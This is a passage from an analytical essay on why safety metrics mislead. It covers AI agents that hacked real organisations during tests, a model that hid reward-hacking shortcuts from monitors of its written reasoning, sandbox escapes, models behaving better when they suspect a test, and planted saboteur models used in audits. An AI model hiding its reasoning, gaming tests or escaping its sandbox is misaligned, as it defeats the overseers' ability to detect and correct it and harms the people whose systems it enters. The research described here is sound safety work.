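OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting such behaviour. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol use tools.

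### Misaligned models or faulty test environments

Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the failures happened because OpenAI and Anthropic ran faulty test environments, not because the models outsmarted their developers. Thallam also argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that many security experts agree basic controls could have stopped such incidents.

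Anthropic's incidents fit this explanation fairly well. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth, which the first search had missed. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured. A model relying on those instructions had some reason to treat its targets as simulated. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

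A faulty environment explains less of what happened at OpenAI. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but that it still had a goal to reach. Other agents saw the same messages and refused to take part, so opportunity alone does not explain why some went ahead. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September. A better sandbox would not have prevented at least one of them, in which a model could not retrieve the earnings data a user had requested and made the data up.

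AISI's test of Mythos 5 is even harder to blame on a set-up mistake, because AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, as it normally did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI ran the model without its usual safeguards against hacking, and has since stopped allowing internet access by default.

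Mythos 5 also scored well beforehand. When Anthropic launched the model in June, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic stated no pass mark in the announcement, the severity of the harm was uncertain, and the assessment may not have included anything like an unprotected hacking test. This case is therefore weaker evidence of a misleading metric than Boeing's hazard class for MCAS or GPT-4o's perfect self-harm score.

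Both companies partly accept each explanation. OpenAI's Kai Chen told Axios that the causes were weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress in model capabilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This mixed explanation seems right. Better isolation would have prevented most of the damage whatever the models were inclined to do, but isolation can fail, and then the outcome depends on what the model is inclined to do.

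The incidents did affect the overall rating. In April, Anthropic had rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low", though higher than for earlier models. By September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", and explained that the incidents had made it less certain. Thallam suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents, one of several proposals for regulating frontier models discussed below.

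### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to check whether the model is cheating. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, such as getting a good score without doing the task. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

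Suppose a model earns 1 point for a task that appears complete and loses 0.5 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. If an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and a shortcut always works, the honest attempt earns 0.4 points on average, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5, and one it doesn't mention earns 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

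How the total number of shortcuts changed depends on what the 11.2% and 36.4% are percentages of. The table shows both possibilities for 1,000 attempts at a task, assuming the model openly discussed a shortcut in 300 of them before the penalty.

| Shortcuts in 1,000 attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Openly discussed | 300 | 117 |
| Unmentioned, if the percentages are shares of all attempts | 112 | 364 |
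| Total in that case | 412 | 481 |
| Unmentioned, if the percentages are shares of all shortcuts | 38 | 67 |
| Total in that case | 338 | 184 |

A team that watched only the first row would conclude that the model was cheating 61% less. If the percentages are shares of all attempts, it was cheating 17% more, although the total would have fallen if the model had started with more than about 413 openly discussed shortcuts. If they are shares of all shortcuts, cheating fell by 46%, but unmentioned shortcuts rose by 77%.

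In both cases the team would also have been less able to notice the problem. To find the unmentioned shortcuts, the team would have to compare the model's actions with its reasoning, which takes more work than searching the reasoning for admissions. Google cites this run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The monitors that OpenAI says would have caught the Hugging Face attack also read the agents' reasoning, so a model trained this way could have been harder for them to catch.

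Nobody was hurt in Google's training run. The case is useful mainly because Google measured both numbers, so readers can see the error in relying on the first.

### Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

After the incidents, Anthropic published a test of what its models do when a flaw in their sandbox lets them escape. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving the model a routine task that something outside the sandbox would help it finish. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test uses 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The task doesn't give the model permission to leave the sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first, so the model cannot do any real damage.

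The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Mythos 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found there without reasonable authorisation in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), apparently describing the same test, reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, whether or not it had a reasonable excuse, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

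The drop from 39% to 3.1% is much too large to be due to chance, and the result for Mythos 5 shows that the test can expose a model that misbehaves. But a model might also get a low score because it recognises the test.

### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. A model may mention this in its reasoning, or researchers may find signs of it only by examining the model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless in tests and behave differently in use.

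AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK government, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's stricter measure counts only cases in which signs inside the model connect its awareness of a test to a choice it made. On that measure, the figure for Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's automated audits was 43%, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

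The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, and the UK government tested an earlier version of the model, so the 96% does not show that the 3.1% is false. A model can also consider that a situation might be a test without being convinced of it or behaving better because of it.

However, it does make the low rate less informative. Suppose Mythos 5.2 was also suspicious in 96% of the sandbox scenarios and never used outside material when suspicious. Then all its failures came from the other 4% of scenarios, where its failure rate was 3.1 ÷ 4, or 78%. If suspicion made no difference, the rate was 3.1% everywhere, and the overall score would be the same. With awareness in only 43% of scenarios, the highest possible rate in the rest would be 3.1 ÷ 57, or 5.4%. So it matters a great deal which measure of awareness applies to the sandbox test.

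*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The task tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. That fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

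Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the added line is much more obvious than the clues in most tests. Still, the result is direct evidence that this model can behave better when it thinks its behaviour is being measured. If suspicion reduced the use of outside material by the same factor of about five, the published score of 3.1% would correspond to about 15% without suspicion, still well below the 39% of Mythos 5.

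The effect on real use also depends on whether the model can tell real work from a test. A model that suspects a test everywhere may be careful everywhere, and its good score would then hold in real use. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, 1,000 clean tests of a coding assistant provide no evidence, but this requires that the model reliably distinguish tests from real work. AISI's researchers therefore measure how well models make this distinction, as well as how often they suspect a test.

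Anthropic does not present the sandbox results as probabilities of failure in real use. It also says that Mythos 5.2's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because the model often suspects it is being tested. It still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. Cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often the model is aware of a test but gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes its behaviour. Without that estimate, outsiders cannot tell how far to adjust the 3.1%.

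## Research on why a good score can mislead

A score can mislead a developer even if nobody cheats and the arithmetic is correct. The best-known explanation is Goodhart's law, discussed earlier in connection with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings. It explains some of the cases so far, but not the Therac-25 or the Cruise accident. Research on testing offers other explanations. A test may measure something other than what its name suggests, and an average may hide the most dangerous errors.

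### Four ways to spoil a metric by optimising for it

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody tries to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimising for a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. It distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

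In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some random error, so choosing the highest score also favours large errors. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model. Their true safety scores average 90, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test adds a random error with the same standard deviation. The highest test score will be about 97 on average, but that version's true score will be only about 93.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest variant to deal with, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. In this example, the developer can estimate the winner's true score simply by halving its lead over the average.

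OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o probably had a slightly inflated score because the company chose it from many versions partly by their test results. But this inflation would not normally make the chosen version worse than the others. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a higher score still suggests a better candidate. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest-scoring candidates tend to be worse than those just below them.

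A proxy can also track the goal over an ordinary range and fail outside it, which is called *extremal* Goodhart. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard ten times in 100 miles, nine times for leaves or shadows and once for a person. Eliminating the nine false alarms makes the ride smoother and does no harm. Eliminating the last hard stop makes the ride smoother still, but the car hits the person. Uber's comfort target would fit this variant if it led the company to restrict emergency braking, which is plausible but unproven. The GPT-4o update is a better example. Users' approval usually indicates a good reply, but OpenAI says training on it helped push the model into flattery.

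*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the proxy but not the goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a teacher who alters pupils' marks. Adding ten points to every mark raises the class average by ten, but the pupils have learned no more than before. Google's penalty on written reasoning fits this variant fairly well, because it made the model discuss shortcuts less often but did not necessarily make it take them less often.

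In *adversarial* Goodhart, a measure fails because somebody else acts on different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. If 900 out of 1,000 dead cobras came from breeders, the official count would be ten times the number of wild cobras killed. Volkswagen's emissions software is a well-documented example. Uber admitted that some of its measures could discourage employees from taking control of a car, although this does not prove that any employee hesitated to do so.

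AI models can now be the adversary that deliberately manipulates a metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this variant out of its experiments because models were then too weak to do this, and warned that this could change. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test of their hacking ability. Evaluation awareness, discussed above with Mythos 5.2, could distort safety scores in a similar way, though a model that behaves better when it suspects a test may not be trying to deceive anyone.

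### Cases that Goodhart's law does not explain

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the classification, argues that the adversarial category is too broad and that regressional effects are not what Goodhart had in mind. A broader definition of Goodhart's law makes it seem to explain more accidents. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, accepting only systems that score above a threshold counts as selection pressure, and this is enough for regressional and extremal effects. By that standard, almost any safety target could produce a Goodhart effect.

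But several of the metrics above would have been just as misleading if nobody had tried to improve them. The record contains no evidence that the Therac-25's maker adjusted the machine to improve its fault tree results, and the fault tree's failure probabilities were a poor guide to the risk from the start. Cruise wanted a low crash rate, but this did not create the fault that made its car drag a pedestrian, and the crash rate would not have revealed that fault even if the company had never tried to lower the rate.

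It is harder to tell why Boeing assigned MCAS too mild a hazard class. Commercial motives may have made a mild rating more attractive, but an engineer without them could have made the same mistake by relying on the standard assumption about how pilots react.

Keeping a test secret or changing it often makes it harder to optimise for, but doesn't fix a test that measured the wrong thing from the start.

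### Construct validity

Psychologists measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or personality, and use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. Safety can't be observed directly either. GPT-4o's perfect self-harm score, for example, was good evidence about how the model handled straightforward requests for forbidden content, but poor evidence that it was safe for a suicidal teenager.

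Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well researchers deal with this problem when they create benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed these to 445 benchmarks through keyword searches, screening by an AI model and checks by hand. A team of 29 experts then recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, what tasks it used and how it scored answers.

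| Feature of the benchmark | Share |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses a contested definition (among those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Draws its tasks only from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Compares results with statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence that it measures what it claims to | 53.4% |

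Contested definitions were especially common in tests of alignment, which cover qualities such as "harmlessness". Two developers can report high scores for harmlessness and mean different things by it. The lack of statistics also matters, because chance alone often produces a two-point difference between models on a test with 200 questions. A model that gets 94% right on such a test is not clearly better than one that gets 92%.

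A test built from convenient data can be easier than the task it represents. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review covered published research, not the internal tests companies use to make release decisions. The review is therefore good evidence of weak practices in the field, but it does not show how often developers' own safety tests have the same defects.

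Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that models rely too much on how a request sounds and reason poorly about the consequences of fulfilling it. Such a model may refuse a harmless question because it contains an alarming word, but help with a dangerous request phrased in innocent language. If all the harmful prompts in a safety test sound alarming, the model can score well by reacting to the words. Wu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which the wording matches the actual danger in some prompts but not in others.

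The right answer can also depend on who is asking. In the exploratory study *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) evaluated models using profiles of users with different degrees of vulnerability. They conclude that protecting individual users requires different tests from those for universal risks. For example, dieting advice may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and a test that ignores the user gives that advice the same grade in both cases.

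### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

A test may also have a safety-related name but mainly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked for this by comparing safety benchmarks with tests of general ability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 ability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine these into one capability score per model, which captured 71% of the variation between models. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

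In the table, 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are exactly opposite. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
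| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved much like additional ability tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks did the same. A developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which the researchers call *safetywashing*.

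Even the choice of formula can affect whether a score reflects calibration or mostly accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model always gives 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, while another always gives 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure of such predictions, also includes a term equal to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers. This term is 0.0475 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears about five times as good. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

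A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. Some safety problems may really shrink as models become more capable, and Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should then work on other problems. A low correlation is not enough to make a benchmark good, because a test that produced random scores would also have one. The smaller correlations are also very uncertain, because the sample has only 26 models, many from the same families. With that many models, a correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6.

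Knowing what is right is different from doing it. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations on ETHICS, but on the sycophancy test they were also more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. This result had been public for nine months when OpenAI launched its April 2025 update without testing for sycophancy.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may be different today. In later work, Bean and colleagues recommend testing incidental skills separately, such as the ability to answer in a required format, so that a weakness there is not mistaken for a failure at the main task. Evaluation awareness may also link ability to safety scores, because a more capable model may be better at recognising a test.

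### How an average hides severity

A valid test can still mislead if it counts all errors equally. Suppose in 1,000 tasks, system A makes ten trivial errors and system B makes one fatal error. A's accuracy is 99.0% and B's is 99.9%, so a developer who compares accuracy will choose B.

Weighting each error by its harm accounts for severity. If a trivial error has a harm of 1 and a fatal error has a harm of 10,000, A's 10 trivial errors in 1,000 tasks average 0.01 per task. B's one fatal error in 1,000 tasks averages 10 per task, a thousand times as much. The exact weight hardly matters here, because A is better whenever a fatal error is more than ten times as bad as a trivial one.

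However, the weighted comparison depends entirely on one event. If both systems really had the same rate of fatal errors, the single fatal error could just as easily have been A's. By the 3/*n* rule, A's clean record only shows that it makes fewer than about three fatal errors per 1,000 tasks. Weighting by severity emphasizes the errors that matter most, but those are usually the rarest and so the hardest to measure. One alternative is to look for mistakes that could lead to an accident, since these are much more common than accidents.

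### Misread instructions in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers give pilots short spoken instructions in which one wrong number can send an aircraft to the wrong runway or altitude. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested how well eight language models extract the contents of 500 such instructions from transcripts. The usual score for this task, F1, combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the required items it finds. It gives a wrong altitude the same weight as any other wrong item.

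The researchers asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each kind of information. From the ratings they derived weights, such as 1.0 for an aircraft's call sign, its altitude or a runway, 0.8 for a heading and 0.4 for a radio frequency. They then calculated a second score designed so that correct minor items could not make up for a missing critical one. Simplified to one action, it is:

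score = 0.00001^(weight of the missed items ÷ weight of all items)

In one example, the items in an instruction have a total weight of 2.4. A model that misses only the frequency, which has a weight of 0.4, or one sixth of the total, scores about 0.15. A model that misses only the heading scores about 0.02. An ordinary weighted average would give them 0.83 and 0.67.

Two real outputs show how much F1 can miss. One model left out the name of the control unit that a pilot should contact, and its output scored 0.91 on F1 and 0.82 on the new measure. Another dropped the call sign from an instruction to climb, so the output no longer identified the aircraft. That output scored 0.89 on F1 but 0.01 on the new measure.

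*AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss* (Voss, 2026) reports that models could get a perfect semantic score of 1.0 and still misread a runway or an altitude. This cannot be true of F1 as the study defines it, because a wrong runway number counts as an error and lowers the score. The study actually found that such errors lower F1 by too little.

The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.74 on F1 and 0.54 on the new measure, and extracted everything required from only 44% of the instructions. Some of the gap between the two averages is due to the new measure's formula, which penalises any omission heavily. With the same severity weights in an ordinary average, GPT-5.4 scored 0.77, slightly above its F1, so the gap alone does not prove that F1 overstates safety.

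The controllers' judgements are better evidence. They rated whether each of 200 outputs preserved the meaning of the instruction, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the new measure and 0.44 with F1. They also compared pairs of outputs in which the one with the higher F1 had lost something critical. The new measure agreed with their preference 76% of the time, compared with 41% for F1. Since the pairs were meant to expose F1's weakness, 41% is surprisingly high, and controllers apparently did not always consider the lost item decisive.

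The choice of score can also change which model looks better. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly lower F1 than GPT-4o mini (0.63 vs. 0.65) but scored considerably higher on the new measure (0.43 vs. 0.34).

In a second task, the models checked 1,000 artificial readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction to confirm it. GPT-4o mini scored 79% at telling whether a readback was correct, and Qwen-Plus scored 78%. But GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46% of all cases, compared with 5% for Qwen-Plus. The two models had nearly identical scores on the new measure in the first task, so even a score that accounts for severity may not predict how well a model does on a related task.

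An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), used 1,000 real transmissions from Singapore's Changi Airport. It found that the leading models often identified more than 94% of call signs, but several models got fewer than one in five runways right. Runways made up only 1.4% of the labelled items, so getting every runway wrong would barely change a model's plain average over all items.

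That study also shows how testing under convenient conditions can mislead. GPT-4o mini scored 0.45 on a severity-weighted measure when given clean transcripts. When it was given transcripts that speech recognition software had produced from the radio recordings, it scored 0.07 or less and got almost no instructions completely right. Both studies used models available by early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The researchers consider none of the models they tested ready for use in air traffic control.

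### Six causes of a misleading metric

Most of the failures above have more than one of the causes in this table. Running the same test more often would help with only one of these causes, too little exposure.

| Cause | How it misleads | Examples, with the years in their section headings |
|---|---|---|
| Untested conditions | The system meets situations in use that the test left out | Long conversations about suicide with ChatGPT (2024–2026); a pedestrian under a Cruise car (2016–2026) |
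| False assumptions about people | The result holds only if people react as the developer expects | Pilots and MCAS (2012–2020); Uber's test operators (2016–2026) |
| The wrong quantity | The number describes something other than the danger | The Therac-25's hardware failure probabilities (1983–1993); Epic's first sepsis model (2017–2026) |
| Too little exposure | The record is too short to contain rare failures | The Therac-25's 2,700 hours of use (1983–1993); Cruise's first million miles (2016–2026) |
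| Severity averaged away | Trivial and fatal errors count the same | The alleged 80% accuracy goal for TruDi (2017–2026) |
| A system that adapts to the test | Training or the model's own behaviour improves the score more than the safety | The GPT-4o update (2024–2026); Google's penalty on reasoning and possibly Mythos 5.2 (2025–2026) |

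## How to test a metric before relying on it

A developer can test a safety metric by applying it to cases where the right answer is already known. Engineers and researchers have developed several ways to do this, including five that can each catch problems the others tend to miss.

| Method | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted failures | Systems that are certainly unsafe | A metric that unsafe systems pass | Dangers unlike the planted ones |
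| Hazard analysis | A description of who and what controls the system | Harms that would not change the metric | How likely each harm is |
| External validation and staged release | Data and users the developer did not select, and a stopping rule | Differences between tests and real use | Harms too rare or slow to appear early |
| Safety case | An explicit claim, and people willing to attack it | Hidden assumptions | Assumptions that nobody questions |
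| Conservative Bayesian inference | A defensible belief about the system before testing | Claims that need more exposure than there has been | Errors in that belief |

### Planted failures

Passing a metric is informative only if an unsafe system would probably have failed it. A developer can estimate how often unsafe systems pass by running the metric on systems deliberately built to be unsafe, or on old ones kept because they have known faults. Cruise's recalled software, for example, had a good crash rate despite its fault.

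AI researchers plant failures in *auditing games*, in which one team builds a model with a hidden problem and other teams try to find it. Anthropic's researchers proposed the method in 2025. They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to reward, and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams of people who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

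People who have learned the answer cannot play the same game again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes replacing them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents. A different agent wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers named, and in 88% of runs its test correctly distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Any developer could check whether its own metric can make the same distinction.

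Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's pre-release audit by planting failures for it to find. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless models. An automated agent tested all five. A human auditor who did not know which were which then studied the results for up to two hours and classified all five models correctly.

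The average scores for misaligned behaviour did much worse. They were clearly raised for only one of the three saboteurs, so a developer who relied on them would have passed the other two. The automated agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores over thousands of transcripts hid this. The averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with Anthropic's released models, which misbehave less than the harmless models in this experiment.

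Three planted failures are too few to estimate how often the full audit would miss one. An audit that misses 63% of planted failures still has a 5% chance of catching three out of three. It would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10%.

The result also depends on how the researchers plant the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator with various tools could make ten guesses about each model. It named the right behaviour in 51% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess.

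Suppose that failing to name the behaviour counts as a pass. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, 10% of systems are unsafe and safe ones pass 95% of the time. A pass would then lower the chance that a system is unsafe from 10% to about 5% if any problem it has resembles the easy type, but only to about 8% if it resembles the hard type. A developer does not know beforehand which type a real problem will resemble.

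### Hazard analysis that starts from losses

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to what could cause it. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps:

1. List the losses that would be unacceptable, such as a death, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows the people, teams and programs that give commands and the feedback they receive.
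3. For each command, ask whether it could cause a hazard if it is missing, if somebody gives it in the wrong situation, at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out how each of these unsafe commands could come about.

The analyst can check a metric by adding a fifth question: would the metric change if the unsafe command occurred? The table applies this check to one command from an earlier case, Cruise's rule that a car should pull over after many kinds of collision.

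| How the command could be unsafe | Possible harm | Would the crash rate change? |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not pull over | It blocks an ambulance | No |
| It pulls over with a person underneath | It drags the person | No |
| It pulls over too soon | It moves before the software has identified what it hit | No |
| It drives too far | It drags the person further | No |

All four answers are no, so Cruise would have needed another measure for what its cars do after a collision.

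STPA can reveal dangers even when every part works as designed, so it suits accidents such as the MCAS crashes, where a faulty sensor was only part of the problem. But it does not estimate probabilities, and it depends on the analysts' knowledge of the system.

The evidence that STPA works is encouraging but thin. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of the company's services. Mylius reports that they found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This estimate was made afterwards, without a comparison group. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same problems.

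*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies the labour required as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA, and describes an AI tool that does part of the work. The tool's developers then applied STPA to it and found new hazards, such as someone emailing a report before resolving its errors.

### External validation and staged release

Evaluators should fix the threshold and define what counts as a failure before they see the results of an external validation. The definition should not depend on the developer's own labels, which were one reason Epic's first sepsis model scored much better in the company's evaluation than at Michigan.

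A staged release extends the evaluation to real use. The developer gives the system to a few users or one city, counts failures, and expands only if the count stays low enough. This limits the harm from failures while the developer has the least evidence about the system.

The developer has to fix the stopping rule in advance. Suppose that one serious failure in 10,000 conversations is acceptable, that one in 1,000 is not, and that the first stage has 5,000 conversations. An acceptable system should cause 0.5 failures on average, and an unacceptable one five. If the developer stops at the second failure, it will stop 96% of unacceptable systems and 9% of acceptable ones. If it instead explains away each failure as it happens and stops only at the fifth, 44% of unacceptable systems will pass the first stage.

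Cruise's executives kept the fleet running after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A written rule to stop the fleet after one such accident would have settled the question before anyone had a reason to argue about it.

A first stage gives little information about failures so rare that they probably won't occur during it, or about harm that builds up over months. It also works only if somebody notices the failures. After the first Therac-25 overdoses, hospitals and the manufacturer initially looked for other explanations, so a rule based on confirmed overdoses would not have stopped the machines in time.

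### Safety cases and the search for defeaters

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claims.

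The next task is to look for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate. Boeing's rating of MCAS can be written out in this form:

- **Claim:** a false activation of MCAS is no worse than a "major" failure.
- **Argument:** pilots will notice the stabiliser moving and quickly correct it.
- **Evidence:** in a simulator, pilots coped with the movement.
- **Defeater:** a false sensor reading also sets off the stick shaker and other alerts, which the simulator tests left out.

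Boeing could have answered this objection with new tests, a second sensor or a more severe rating. Writing out the argument doesn't guarantee that anyone will raise the right objection, but it gives reviewers a specific assumption to challenge, instead of only the word "major" in a table.

The opposite danger is "paper safety", a safety case that only confirms a decision already made. The people looking for defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong) therefore need enough independence to stop a release, and the developer has to update the case when the system or its surroundings change.

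### Checking the assumptions in use

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to keep checking the safety case after release. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains the main tool for this, the *safety performance indicator* (SPI), which links a measurement to one claim in the safety case and sets a threshold for it. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as false and respond, for example by lowering the cars' speed or grounding the fleet.

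Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators count earlier signs of danger, such as unexpected activations of an emergency system. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Some of the most useful indicators test assumptions. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) says that safety performance indicators (SPIs) should answer several questions, including whether the safety case's assumptions are true. Leveson's *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* builds leading indicators from assumptions about why accidents occur. Uber, for example, assumed that its test operators would watch the road. The share of time they spent looking away would have been a good leading indicator, and the company could have measured it with the video cameras already in the cars. A threshold on that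 share could have given a warning before anyone was hurt.

A claim in a safety case can be false even when none of its indicators has crossed its threshold, because each indicator detects only some of the ways the claim could fail. A large safety case also has too many claims to monitor them all. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a serious loss occurs and no indicator for the lower-level claims has crossed its threshold, the set of indicators is inadequate and the developer has to extend it. This check finds the gap only after a loss, and they acknowledge that the limits of safety performance indicators on a large scale are not well studied.

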